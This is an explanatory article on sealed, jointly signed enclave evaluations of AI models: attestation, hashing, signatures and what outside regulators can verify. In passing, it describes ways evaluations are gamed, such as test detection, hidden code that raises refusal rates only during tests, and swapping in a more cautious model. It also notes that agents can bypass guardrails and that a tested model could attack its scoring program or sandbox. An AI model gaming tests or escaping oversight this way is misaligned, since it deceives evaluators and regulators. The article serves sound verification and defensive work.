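# What a Jointly Signed Enclave Evaluation Proves to Outsiders, and What It Does Not

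## How a sealed evaluation works and who relies on it

In a jointly signed enclave evaluation, two organisations test an artificial intelligence model inside a sealed part of a computer, and both sign the result. The developer owns the model and keeps its weights secret (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model replies). The evaluator supplies the test and usually keeps its questions secret. The sealed part is called an enclave, or trusted execution environment. It is isolated by hardware and its memory is encrypted, so the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter it. An outsider is anyone who relies on the result without having taken part, such as a regulator, another state, a customer or the public.

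In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first enclave test of a secret commercial model against secret questions. Other organisations had rehearsed the technique in 2024 with public material.

Ordinary evaluation is older and simpler than sealed evaluation. Evaluators give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. Some tests measure what a model can do in areas such as hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. Developers use the findings to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. Developers do most of this testing themselves, but in late September 2026 executives of six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

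### Why neither side will show its hand

An external evaluator needs the model's replies to its questions. Until recently, either the evaluator sent its questions to the developer's servers or the developer sent the evaluator the model's weights, so one side had to risk exposing material it had good reason to protect.

Evaluators worry that their questions will leak into training. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student seeing the exam paper beforehand, which makes a perfect score meaningless. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined, and another that found leaks inflated scores more when more material had leaked and when the model was larger. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also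 be dangerous in themselves. Developers can promise not to log what an evaluator sends, but the evaluator cannot confirm that they keep the promise.

The same problem could also be deliberate. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, recall that Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signs, and changed the car's behaviour accordingly. An AI developer that hosts the test on its own servers usually knows when it is happening, so it doesn't need to build such a detector.

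Developers invest heavily in a model's weights, and a thief could use them to cause harm. Trask and colleagues know of no external evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights so that a test could stay secret.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation. Each party has a set of private information, *P*, and a set of things it requires from the other, *R*. With *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator, a mutual privacy problem exists when *P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty. They count access to a model as information, so the weights belong to the first intersection. It is less obvious why the evaluator's questions belong to the second, since the owner rarely needs to read them. But the owner does want assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and the easiest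 way to get it is to monitor the questions.

This formalism has two actors and does not include outsiders, who can inspect neither the weights nor the questions. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an August 2026 opinion piece in Homeland Security Newswire, complained that people outside a different closed arrangement, a government testing scheme with unpublished criteria, would have to take the participants' word. Bucknall and colleagues find the case for public visibility compelling but doubt that it requires publishing everything. They suggest that an official body might accredit evaluators, or that evaluators might disclose more where the subject is less sensitive.

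One old remedy is to have a neutral intermediary receive the model and the questions, run the test and report the score, but both sides must then trust the intermediary with their secrets. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private testing of language models, describes both this arrangement and one in which an enclave replaces the intermediary.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. With the functions in use, nobody can feasibly reconstruct an unguessable file from its hash or find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its weights without publishing the weights, and anyone who later receives a file can compare hashes to tell whether it is the same one.

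To sign a message digitally, the signer uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a signature over the message. It publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature against the message. If someone alters the message afterwards, the check fails. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly those bytes, but it is not evidence that the message is true.

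*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". When the enclave starts, the chip generates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, decrypting data only as the computation needs them. Someone who removed the memory modules and read them would find scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Intel and AMD build processors with this feature, and Nvidia offers it in the graphics chips that run AI models.

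Before sending anything to a remote machine, an evaluator needs to know that it has a real enclave and what software the enclave is running, which encryption alone would not show. The hardware takes a hash, called a measurement, of the software loaded into the enclave. In the design of Trask and colleagues, the software loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the application, and each layer hashes the next before handing over control. The chip puts the measurements in an attestation report and signs it.

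That signature is meaningful only if the key belongs to a genuine chip. During production, the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can trace the signature on an attestation report back to the manufacturer. Engineers call this the root of trust. If the chip's secrets leak, or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to issue certificates, no conclusion that depends on them is reliable.

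On its own, a measurement shows that some fixed software is running, but not which software. To identify the software, somebody has to build it from its published source code, compute the hash and check that it matches the measurement. To keep an old report from passing as a new one, the party reading the report also sends the enclave a random number, called a nonce, which the new report has to contain.

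The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for these guarantees to hold. A larger base is riskier, because a flaw in any layer can break the guarantees. Some parts, such as the processor's internal code, are closed, so the parties have to trust the manufacturer about those parts.

### Privacy and veracity

Trask and colleagues distinguish two risks of computing on someone else's machine. The owner might read the data, a failure of privacy, or might run a different program from the one requested and return false results, a failure of veracity. An enclave addresses privacy by encrypting memory and veracity through the signed measurement.

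Both guarantees require some trust. According to Trask and colleagues, the owner of the machine would have to collude with the hardware manufacturer to break either one, so a user who thinks that unlikely has strong grounds for confidence. The guarantees also depend on the software inside the enclave. If it leaves a remote login open, an administrator can enter after the chip has signed the measurement and change the program. If it runs uninspected code, that code might copy the data out. The measurement can be accurate even if the program leaks data, so somebody has to read the program.

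Outsiders can directly use the guarantee of veracity, which is that a stated program ran on stated inputs and produced the stated output. The guarantee of privacy protects the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions. Outsiders have no secrets in the machine, so privacy helps them only indirectly, because a test that stays secret is harder to train for. Neither guarantee covers whether the program was a good test.

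### The sequence of a sealed evaluation

Enclaves came into use to protect a cloud company's customers from the company itself. A sealed evaluation must also protect two users of the same machine from each other. Trask and colleagues explain this with the millionaires' problem, a puzzle in which two people want to learn who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a short public program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts an enclave with that program, and both check the signed measurement before either enters a number.

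An AI evaluation follows the same pattern with heavier inputs. Details differ between designs, but the general order is this:

1. The parties agree on the code. The evaluator contributes the test suite, meaning the questions or tasks with the reference answers or grading rules that belong to them, and the program that administers it. The developer contributes the software that runs the model. If that software contains trade secrets, Trask and colleagues allow a party to black out passages, provided the enclave confirms that the hidden passages call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data outside.
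2. One party starts the enclave, often on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off and no other privilege.
3. Each party requests an attestation report and checks the manufacturer's certificates, its own nonce and the measurements. If anything fails to match, it sends nothing.
4. The developer encrypts its weights and the evaluator its questions so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
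5. Once both have approved the code, the enclave puts the questions to the model. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each reply counts as a pass or a failure.
6. The enclave releases the output that the parties agreed on, usually a total or an average, to one or both of them. It then shuts down and erases what it held.
7. The parties sign the result and publish it in a signed record, together with the relevant hashes and the attestation report.

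Commercial versions of step 4, loading the weights, already exist. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a specification from the company Opaque in which a key broker, a program that holds the key to the encrypted weights, issues a single-use challenge. The hardware's reply must bind that challenge to a measurement of the running software. The broker then checks the certificates and signatures, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the reply is fresh. If the reply fails on any point, the weights stay locked.

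Trask and colleagues end their procedure at step 6, when the two parties have what they wanted. The parties add step 7 only if they want to convince somebody else. In that step, the developer and the evaluator each sign with their own key, and these signatures are separate from the chip's signature on the attestation report.

### Whom the procedure protects

Each safeguard in the sequence addresses a participant's suspicion. Memory encryption is meant to keep the cloud operator from looking at the data. The developer and evaluator both approve the code because the evaluator's program might leak the weights, or the developer's software might copy the questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) states the aim that each party should learn the final result and nothing else about what the other contributed.

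Isaac and colleagues name policymakers, researchers and businesses as people who need to trust test results. OpenMined, the non-profit organisation that wrote the software for the 2024 and 2026 trials, argues in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that doubts about leaked questions weaken confidence in AI evaluation worldwide. But the people who need to trust the results arrive after the enclave has shut down, and they did not perform the checks in step 3 themselves.

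The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for internet engineers, defines three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the verdict to decide whether to trust the attester. In a sealed evaluation, the enclave is the attester, and the developer and the evaluator each act as both verifier and relying party. Trask and colleagues insist that no participant has to accept another's verdict. An outsider is also a relying party, but it did not choose the nonce, approve the code or see what either side loaded. It can repeat some of the checks if the parties publish enough.

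In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, a regulator agrees on the test code and the questions with the evaluator before anything runs. The regulator then knows what the test contains and is no longer an outsider in that respect. Customers and foreign governments will seldom get the same access.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer and an evaluator publish a signed record of a sealed evaluation and that, according to the record, the developer's model received 1,000 dangerous requests and gave 12 unsafe replies, a rate of 1.2%. The model's weights and the requests remain secret.

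A regulator in another country now has to decide whether to let the model into its hospitals and schools. It took no part in the test and has only the published record. Before relying on the 1.2%, it would want to know:

- Did these two organisations really sign this record, and has anyone changed it since?
- Which weights, code and requests do the published hashes stand for, given that the regulator cannot see the files?
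- Did a genuine chip sign the attestation report, and was that chip secure on the day?
- Are the 1,000 requests a fair sample of what a malicious user would ask, and who decided that a reply was unsafe?
- Would the same weights give 12 unsafe replies if the parties ran the test again, or with different settings?
- Is the model in the enclave the one that people now use, with the same instructions, filters and tools around it?
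- How many times did the parties run the test before they signed, and could they have agreed to certify a flattering number?

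## What the signed record contains and how to check it

The regulator in the example has nothing but the signed record. What it can establish depends on which fields the parties included and which key signed each of them. A complete record contains the following:

| Field | Symbol | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | h(M) | Software inside the enclave computes it |
| Hash of the audit code, the program that puts the questions and counts the outcomes | h(AC) | Software inside the enclave computes it |
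| Hash of the test suite | h(AD) | Software inside the enclave computes it |
| Result | R | The audit code produces it |
| Nonce | n | A participant chooses it |
| Time | t | The enclave's clock supplies it |
| Attestation report | A | The chip produces and signs it |
| Enclave's signature | σ<sub>enclave</sub> | The enclave signs with a key that it generated when it started |
| Party signatures | σ<sub>developer</sub>, σ<sub>evaluator</sub> | Each party signs with its own key |

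The letters M, AC, AD and R come from Schnabl and colleagues. They write an attestation as *A*<sub>M, AC, AD → R</sub>, which means that an enclave ran audit code AC with audit data AD against model M and obtained the result R. Hashes take the place of the secret files. With the nonce, the time and the parties' signatures added, the whole record is:

- *B* = ( h(M), h(AC), h(AD), R, n, t )
- *A* = ( m, v, pk, n ), together with the chip's signature over these four values
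- σ<sub>enclave</sub> = Sign<sub>sk</sub>( *B* )
- σ<sub>developer</sub> = Sign<sub>developer</sub>( *B*, *A*, σ<sub>enclave</sub> ), and likewise for the evaluator
- Record = ( *B*, *A*, σ<sub>enclave</sub>, σ<sub>developer</sub>, σ<sub>evaluator</sub> )

Here m is the measurement, and v is the version of the chip's firmware. The enclave generates a key pair, keeps the private key sk, and puts the public key pk in the attestation report. The chip's signature covers pk, and the enclave signs the body *B* with sk, so a reader can trace the result back to the chip in two steps.

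A designer can also put a hash of the body in the attestation report, so that the chip signs it directly. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes this as the standard way to tie an output to a machine and notes that Intel's SGX enclaves have a field for it.

The chip measures only the software that loads at the start. The weights and the test suite arrive later in encrypted form, and the software inside the enclave decrypts and hashes them. The chip therefore supports h(M) only indirectly, by identifying the program, which anyone can read to confirm that it hashes whatever weights it receives. An operator has to include this hashing step deliberately, and Sokolov observes that not all deployments do. If a record lacks a hash of the weights, outsiders must rely entirely on the developer's word for which model was tested.

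The result field covers only what the audit code produced inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues report that in the August 2026 trial of a Google model, staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit evaluator, decrypted and judged the model's outputs. An enclave's signature on such outputs would cover the model's replies but not the score, which would still depend on AVERI's account of its own grading.

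An earlier paper, *ML Property Attestation using TEEs* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), proposed an "accuracy attestation", in which an enclave signs a statement linking a model to its score on a test set. In a trial on a small image classifier, starting the enclave took about 36 seconds, computing the accuracy took 3.5 seconds, and producing the attestation took 6 milliseconds. Any number of people can then check the attestation without involving the enclave again.

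### The protocol in *Attestable Audits*

Schnabl and colleagues published pseudocode for an audit of a secret language model. It runs as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and generates a key pair. It obtains an attestation report containing the public key and publishes the report.
2. The developer checks the report, uses the enclave's public key to set up a shared secret key, encrypts the weights with that key and sends them.
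3. The evaluator makes the same checks and sends the audit code and the test data in the same way.
4. The enclave creates a sandbox, a walled-off area from which untrusted code cannot reach the rest of the software. The audit code runs the model there and returns one aggregated result, R.
5. The enclave hashes the weights, and it hashes the audit code and the data together. It obtains a new attestation report that contains both hashes.
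6. The enclave publishes R and the new report in a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to rewrite old ones. It then shuts down.

The sandbox matters because the enclave hashes the files after the run. Without the sandbox, hostile audit code could alter the files first, and the published hashes would not match what ran.

In the paper's prose, the final attestation binds the model and the audit to the result R, but in its pseudocode, the call that creates the attestation takes only the two hashes, and the enclave publishes R separately. If an engineer followed the pseudocode exactly, anyone controlling the channel out of the enclave could replace R with another number, and the attestation would still pass every check. To fix this, the engineer only has to add R to what the chip signs.

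Sokolov tested a binding of this kind on a software emulation of a security chip, so his experiment shows that the method works but gives no hardware guarantee. He had the emulated chip sign a hash of a record's outcome together with a nonce. The check failed when he presented a forged outcome with the genuine signature, and when he answered a new nonce with an old report. When he changed the value that stood for the model, the signature was valid but the measurements no longer matched the reference.

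Another drawback of the combined hash of code and data is that only someone who has both can check it. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the regulator holds both files and can recompute the hash. An outsider who has the code, perhaps because the evaluator published it, but not the secret questions cannot confirm that this code ran. Separate hashes, as in the formula above, avoid this problem.

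Schnabl and colleagues leave protection against replayed reports out of their protocol listing but say a real system would need it. Their protocol also uses only hardware signatures, with none from the developer or the evaluator, so a log entry would not identify either party unless they came forward.

### What the prototype scored and cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon product that runs on ordinary processors and cannot use a graphics chip. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta with 8 billion weights, which they compressed to 4 bits each to fit the available memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions, XSum contains news articles to summarize, and ToxicChat contains user messages, some written to trick a model into dropping its safeguards.

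For comparison, they ran the compressed model on similar machines without an enclave, and an uncompressed version on an Nvidia L40S graphics chip (GPU):

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
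| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

A token is a short piece of text, about four characters of English in these tests. The compressed model's scores inside the enclave are close to its scores outside, so the enclave did not noticeably distort the measurement. The GPU's accuracy and summaries are better mostly because it used uncompressed weights and a longer context.

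The paper's table and text disagree on how much more the enclave costs than a GPU. In the table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The introduction, however, puts the enclave's cost at 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU, and the conclusion repeats 21.7 for the enclave prototype. That figure matches $2.61 divided by $0.12, which compares an ordinary processor *without* an enclave to a GPU. Adding the enclave multiplies the ordinary processor's cost by $5.80 / $2.61, or about 2.2, and 2.2 × 21.7 gives the table's ratio of about 48.

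The missing GPU caused most of the expense. The enclave roughly doubled the rest, mainly because the operator had to rent a machine twice the size to give the enclave four cores of its own. Enclaves that include a GPU have since removed much of this expense. Trask and colleagues, who used an Nvidia H100, cite an Nvidia article for an overhead below 5%. They regard legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle now.

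### Evidence from the chip, testimony from the parties

The record contains two kinds of signatures. The chip uses a key that neither party holds to sign a measurement it took itself. As long as the hardware is sound, neither the developer nor the evaluator can obtain that signature for software that did not load, so the signature is evidence about a computation. The enclave's signature extends this evidence to the hashes and the result.

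A party can sign anything it likes, a point Sokolov makes about the logs that companies keep of their AI agents' actions. He compares such a log to an aircraft crew's logbook, whose reader has to rely on the crew even if the crew is scrupulous. He compares hardware evidence to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

In a sealed evaluation, the parties' signatures carry three statements that no chip could make:

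- The developer states that the weights with hash h(M) are those of its model X.
- The evaluator states that the file with hash h(AD) is the test suite it meant to use.
- Both state that they agree to the publication of the result.

The record should spell out these statements next to the signatures. If a party signs only a list of hashes, what it meant by signing is open to dispute. The developer, for example, could later claim it had only acknowledged receiving the result.

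Because both organisations signed the record, neither can plausibly disown it later unless it can show that someone stole its signing key. An evaluator that suspected a trick would not want its name on the developer's flattering score, and a developer would not sign a damaging score from a test it believed the evaluator had bungled. The regulator can conclude from the two signatures that neither organisation raised an objection serious enough to stop publication.

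Although both parties signed the record, they can corroborate each other only on matters that both observed, such as which code they approved, whether the attestation report passed their checks before they sent their files, and what result they received. The evaluator never saw the weights, so the statement that they belong to model X rests on the developer's word alone. Similarly, only the evaluator can confirm that the questions were the intended ones, because the developer never saw them.

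Two signatures also do not show that the signers are independent of each other. If the evaluator depends on the developer for its income, the fact that it did not object means little.

### Signing the plan and signing the result

Before the run, the parties can sign a plan that lists the three hashes, the settings, the number of runs and the form of the output. After the run, they can sign the result.

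Signing the plan fixes the terms of the evaluation before anyone knows the score. If the plan specifies 1,000 requests and a particular grading rule, the parties cannot drop 50 awkward requests or soften the rule after seeing the outcome without departing from the plan they both signed. The plan cannot contain the result, so by itself it shows only what the parties intended to do.

A signature on the result identifies the number, but it also lets either party block the record by refusing to sign. A developer that dislikes a result of 12 unsafe replies can decline, and outsiders may never learn that the test took place. If the parties sign only after seeing the result, the public sees only the records that both were willing to publish.

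A regulator would do best to ask for both the plan and the result, with the plan made public before the run. A missing result would then be visible, and someone would have to explain it. The parties could also agree in the plan that the enclave will publish its output directly, as it does in the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues. In the procedure of Trask and colleagues, the parties approve the code, which resembles signing a plan, but they send that approval to the enclave and don't have to show it to anyone else. Even with automatic publication, the party that rents the enclave can prevent a result from being published by switching the enclave off before the run ends.

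### The outsider's checks

An outsider can check a fully published record on an ordinary computer, without the weights or the questions. The order matters, since each step relies on the one before:

1. **Certificate chain.** The outsider follows the chip's signature on the attestation report through the certificates to the manufacturer's root certificate. It should get the root certificate from the manufacturer, because a forger could supply a matching false one with the record.
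2. **Revocation and firmware version.** It checks whether the manufacturer has withdrawn any certificate in the chain, and whether the firmware was recent enough to include the fixes for known flaws. According to Trask and colleagues, the firmware's security version goes into the key that signs the report, so a machine with old firmware cannot pass it off as new.
3. **Measurements.** It compares the measurement m with the value that somebody has obtained by building the software that the parties claim to have used.
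4. **The enclave's key.** It confirms that the public key pk in the attestation report is the one that verifies the enclave's signature. Otherwise somebody could attach a genuine report from one machine to a result from another.
5. **The result.** It verifies the enclave's signature over the hashes, the result, the nonce and the time. If anyone has changed the 12 to a 2, this check fails.
6. **Party keys.** It verifies the developer's and the evaluator's signatures over the whole record, using public keys that it obtained from the two organisations themselves or from a certificate authority it trusts.

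Even when the first step succeeds, the chain may end at a company other than the chip's manufacturer. Amazon, for example, signs the reports of its Nitro Enclaves. In the 2026 trial, Trask and colleagues relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, which they acknowledge increased the trust placed in Google. Google was also the developer, so an outsider checking such a report would have to trust one of the two parties for a check that was supposed to rely on the hardware instead.

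The third step depends on someone keeping the list of approved measurements up to date. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a proposal for checking automated reviews of funding applications, names a current list as one condition for relying on an attestation. If the list still includes software that engineers have since found to be flawed, the comparison will succeed when it should fail.

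The checks also fail in different ways. A missing certificate leaves the outsider without evidence, while a valid signature over an unexpected measurement is evidence that a genuine chip reported software other than what the parties claimed. Sokolov labels this second outcome "Contested" to distinguish it from a report that is merely out of date.

### Freshness, and whom a nonce convinces

None of these six checks tells the outsider when the run took place. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic attestation as

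σ = Sign<sub>sk<sub>TEE</sub></sub>( Hash(Code), nonce )

where sk<sub>TEE</sub> is the chip's secret attestation key. Suppose the evaluator generates a nonce at ten o'clock, sends it to the enclave and receives a report containing it a minute later. Nobody could have guessed the number beforehand, so the evaluator knows that the chip signed the report during that minute.

When the regulator reads the nonce in the published record months later, it can't tell when the evaluation ran. It didn't choose the nonce and doesn't know when anyone else did, and a number the evaluator generated on the morning of the test looks the same as one from a two-year-old report. The nonce proves freshness only to the participant who chose it, so everyone else has to take that participant's word for the date of the run.

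The time field is not conclusive either, because an enclave usually takes its clock from the surrounding machine, which the operator controls. The enclave's signature is valid even if the time it signs is wrong.

A public timestamp would show outsiders who trust the timestamping service that the record existed by a certain date and has not been altered since. The parties can send a hash of the finished record to an independent service, which sees only the hash and signs it together with the current date, or they can enter the record in a transparency log. The date also helps with the second check, because the regulator can ask which flaws the manufacturer had already fixed by then. And it makes a signature harder to disown by claiming that the key was stolen, because the theft would have to predate the timestamp.

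A timestamp gives only the latest possible date for the run, which could have taken place long before. To establish the earliest possible date, the enclave has to include a value in its attestation report that nobody could have known before that date. Sokolov lists three ways to establish freshness from the internet engineers' reference document on attestation. These are synchronised clocks, nonces, and epoch identifiers, which are values that a central source distributes to many machines at intervals. For outsiders, a public service that issues an unpredictable number every few minutes could serve as that source. If the enclave puts such a number from 9 September in its attestation report before the run, and a log receives the record on 10 September, the run took place between those dates. The parties can also timestamp the plan to prove that they signed it before the run, but this does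 not prove that they had never rehearsed.

### A published record and a press statement

Outsiders have had little to check so far. Isaac and colleagues announced the August 2026 trial on Google DeepMind's website. They named the partners and the type of model, explained the method, and said they could "cryptographically verify" that each side's material stays private. OpenMined published its own account, and Trask and colleagues wrote the technical report. None of these three documents contains a score, a hash of the weights or the test suite, or an attestation report, so only the participants could do the verification, however careful it may have been.

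A reader of these documents cannot carry out any of the six checks and has to take the word of several named organisations for everything, including the statement that an enclave was involved. Their word is worth something, and some of them would suffer if it turned out to be false. It may be all that a first trial needed, since the trial's purpose was to show that two parties could keep their secrets from each other.

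With a fully published record, the regulator can establish the computation for itself and needs the parties' word only for what the hashes stand for and for anything that happened outside the enclave. If the record in the invented example passes all six checks and has a public timestamp, it supports this sentence:

> If the hardware's guarantee held, then by the date of the timestamp an enclave running software with measurement m had run audit code with hash h(AC) on weights with hash h(M) and a test suite with hash h(AD), and had returned a count of 12 unsafe replies to 1,000 requests. The developer states that the weights are those of its model X, and the evaluator states that the suite is the one it meant to use. Both agreed to publish the result.

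## What the hashes of code, weights and test suite reveal

The audit code, the weights and the test suite appear in the signed record only as hashes. A hash identifies a file exactly but does not describe it. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Only someone with a copy of the file can compare it with the hash. Everyone else learns only that the parties have committed to one particular file and cannot swap it for another later.

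The three hashes are not equally useful because outsiders can often get the code, sometimes a few test questions, and almost never the weights.

### Rebuilding public code

Rebuilding a program from its public source code may produce a different hash even when the source code is the same. Ordinary build tools may insert the date or a folder name into the finished program, or pack its parts in a different order each time, and changing a single byte changes the hash. Engineers can remove this variation so that the same source code always produces an identical file, which is called a reproducible build.

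Trask and colleagues want reproducible builds for every layer above the chip's own firmware. An outsider can then rely on an auditor or another independent rebuilder, because all honest rebuilders get the same hash. If the enclave ran something other than the published source, a single honest rebuilder could expose the substitution by publishing the mismatch. A false accusation would not last long, since anyone can repeat the build. But someone competent has to do the rebuilding, and if no one has reported a mismatch, it may be because no one has checked.

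Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the chip's closed internal code. But Trask and colleagues point out that every user of the hardware has the same code, so a machine's operator cannot prepare a special version to deceive one victim.

A successful rebuild shows which source code ran, but not whether that code was well designed. Suppose the audit code in the invented example counted a reply as unsafe only if it was longer than 200 words. Everyone who rebuilt it would get the expected hash, but the count of 12 unsafe replies would still be misleading. If the code is public, a critic can find this line and object to it.

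### Secret and redacted code

If a party keeps its code private, outsiders can tell from the code's hash that the code was fixed, but not what it did. They learn no more from it than from the hash of the weights. If the other party has read the code, outsiders can rely on that party's word about what it did.

Redaction is a compromise between publishing the code and hiding it. Trask and colleagues reason that programs are built from functions, which are built from smaller functions, and that at some level these are too basic to contain a trade secret. The developer's inference code, the software that runs the model, may be a long series of calls to PyTorch or JAX, two public machine learning libraries. The secret is in how the developer combines the calls, so the developer can black out those passages and a tool called syft-restrict checks them against the agreed allow-list of functions.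 The list would include adding two arrays of numbers but not starting a network server. The evaluator can hide parts of its own method in the same way, using an allow-list that also excludes functions that could leak the weights.

An allow-list limits where hidden code can send data, which matters most to the participants, but it does not limit what the code computes. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and a hidden line could add a constant to the scores of tokens that begin a refusal. The model would then refuse dangerous requests more often in the test than elsewhere. That line would pass the check because it uses only array addition.

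To close this gap, the parties could let a third organisation read the hidden passages under a confidentiality agreement and sign a statement that includes the code's hash. Outsiders would have to trust that organisation, but they would have a statement from someone other than the two parties.

### A public program with a secret part

Much of a sealed evaluation is loaded after the hardware has measured the software. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with the same structure but a different purpose. An AI agent is a model that can use tools such as web search, and a guardrail is a filter that checks its inputs, outputs and tool calls. People who use an agent over the internet cannot see whether the guardrail its developer advertises is running.

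Jin and colleagues place an open-source guardrail *g* inside a public program *f*. The program starts in the enclave, and the hardware measures it. The developer then loads its private agent, including its secret instructions. When a user sends a request *x*, the program runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a reply *r*. The hardware signs an attestation report that contains the measurement *m* of the program and the value

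*d* = Hash( *x*, *r* )

The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the hash of the public program *f*, and recomputes *d* from the request and the reply. The user can also read the code of *f* to confirm that it sends every reply through the guardrail and puts the genuine request and reply into *d*. The user can therefore trust *d* without seeing the agent.

Jin and colleagues tested the system by changing a line of the guardrail ten times, and the measurement failed to match each time. They also altered a random byte of the report 100 times and of the reply 100 times, and verification caught every change. Generating replies and running the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave than outside it. A user needed about 5 milliseconds to check a report.

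A valid proof may mean little for safety. The same paper reports that one of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in the ToxicChat dataset, and that 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and build an agent that gets past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. They suggest that users ask for proofs only of guardrails that the research community considers good practice.

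Their test agents also relied on GPT-5.1, a model outside the enclave reached over the internet. A user can learn from the public code which service the program contacts, but has to decide separately whether to trust that service.

In one version, a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram, the signed value covered the reply but not the request. Someone who saw the report later could confirm that the agent had answered "No", but not what it had been asked. A sealed evaluation has the same defect if the enclave signs the result without the hash of the test suite.

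In a sealed evaluation, a public program runs the test on secret weights and questions. An outsider who has read the program can conclude that it tested the model in one fixed file on the questions in another and counted the outcomes by a known rule. The questions may still be too easy, and the weights may belong to a model that nobody uses.

### Why the late arrivals need a sandbox

This conclusion holds only if the secret parts cannot interfere with the public program. Jin and colleagues note that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave could bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement, because the hardware takes the measurement before the enclave receives the agent. They propose accepting only text instructions that contain no executable code.

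A sealed evaluation usually cannot be that strict, because the developer brings inference code and the evaluator brings test code. The public program has to run both in a sandbox, and the sandbox has to protect several things:

- **The enclave's private key.** Code that could read it could sign any result it liked.
- **The function that requests attestation reports.** Code that could call it directly could have the chip sign invented hashes.
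- **The files and their hashes.** The program should hash each file before anything in it runs and keep the file read-only afterwards.
- **The count of outcomes.** The developer's code should be able to return replies to the questions but not to change the running total.

Weights need the same caution. They are meant to be plain numbers, but some common file formats can also contain instructions that run when a program opens the file. The model itself may also be a risk, because a test of hacking ability may let it write and execute commands, and a capable model could attack the program scoring it.

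Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to change its test program, its weights or its sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would automatically halt. The measurements they describe elsewhere in the report would not have this effect, because the enclave measures each layer only once, as it loads. To stop a model that rewrites its test during a run, engineers would need software that keeps measuring throughout, or a sandbox that the model cannot escape.

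### What the hash of the weights fixes

The enclave must compute h(M) itself, from the decrypted file it is about to load. If the record contained a hash the developer had calculated elsewhere, the developer could hash its main product but load a more cautious model. The signatures would all be valid, but the hash would refer to a model the enclave never tested.

When the enclave computes the hash of the weights, outsiders learn that one specific file was tested, but not who trained the model, how large it is or whether its training data included the questions. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) write in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that developers may regard even the size of the weights as highly sensitive. The hash does not reveal that size, because it has the same length for every file.

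McCann-Sayles and Verma, who write for the enclave hosting company Tinfoil, also claim that with this technique "auditors know they're testing the correct weights". This is true only if the auditor already has a hash it knows to be correct, which normally only the developer can supply.

Anyone can check the hash of a public model by downloading the weights and hashing them. The hash of a secret model is mainly useful for comparing records. If two evaluators publish the same h(M), outsiders know that both tested the same weights, even without seeing them. Models with different hashes may still be nearly identical, because saving the same numbers in another format, or rounding them to save memory, changes the hash. The record should therefore name the file format, and a developer that uses several formats should list a hash for each.

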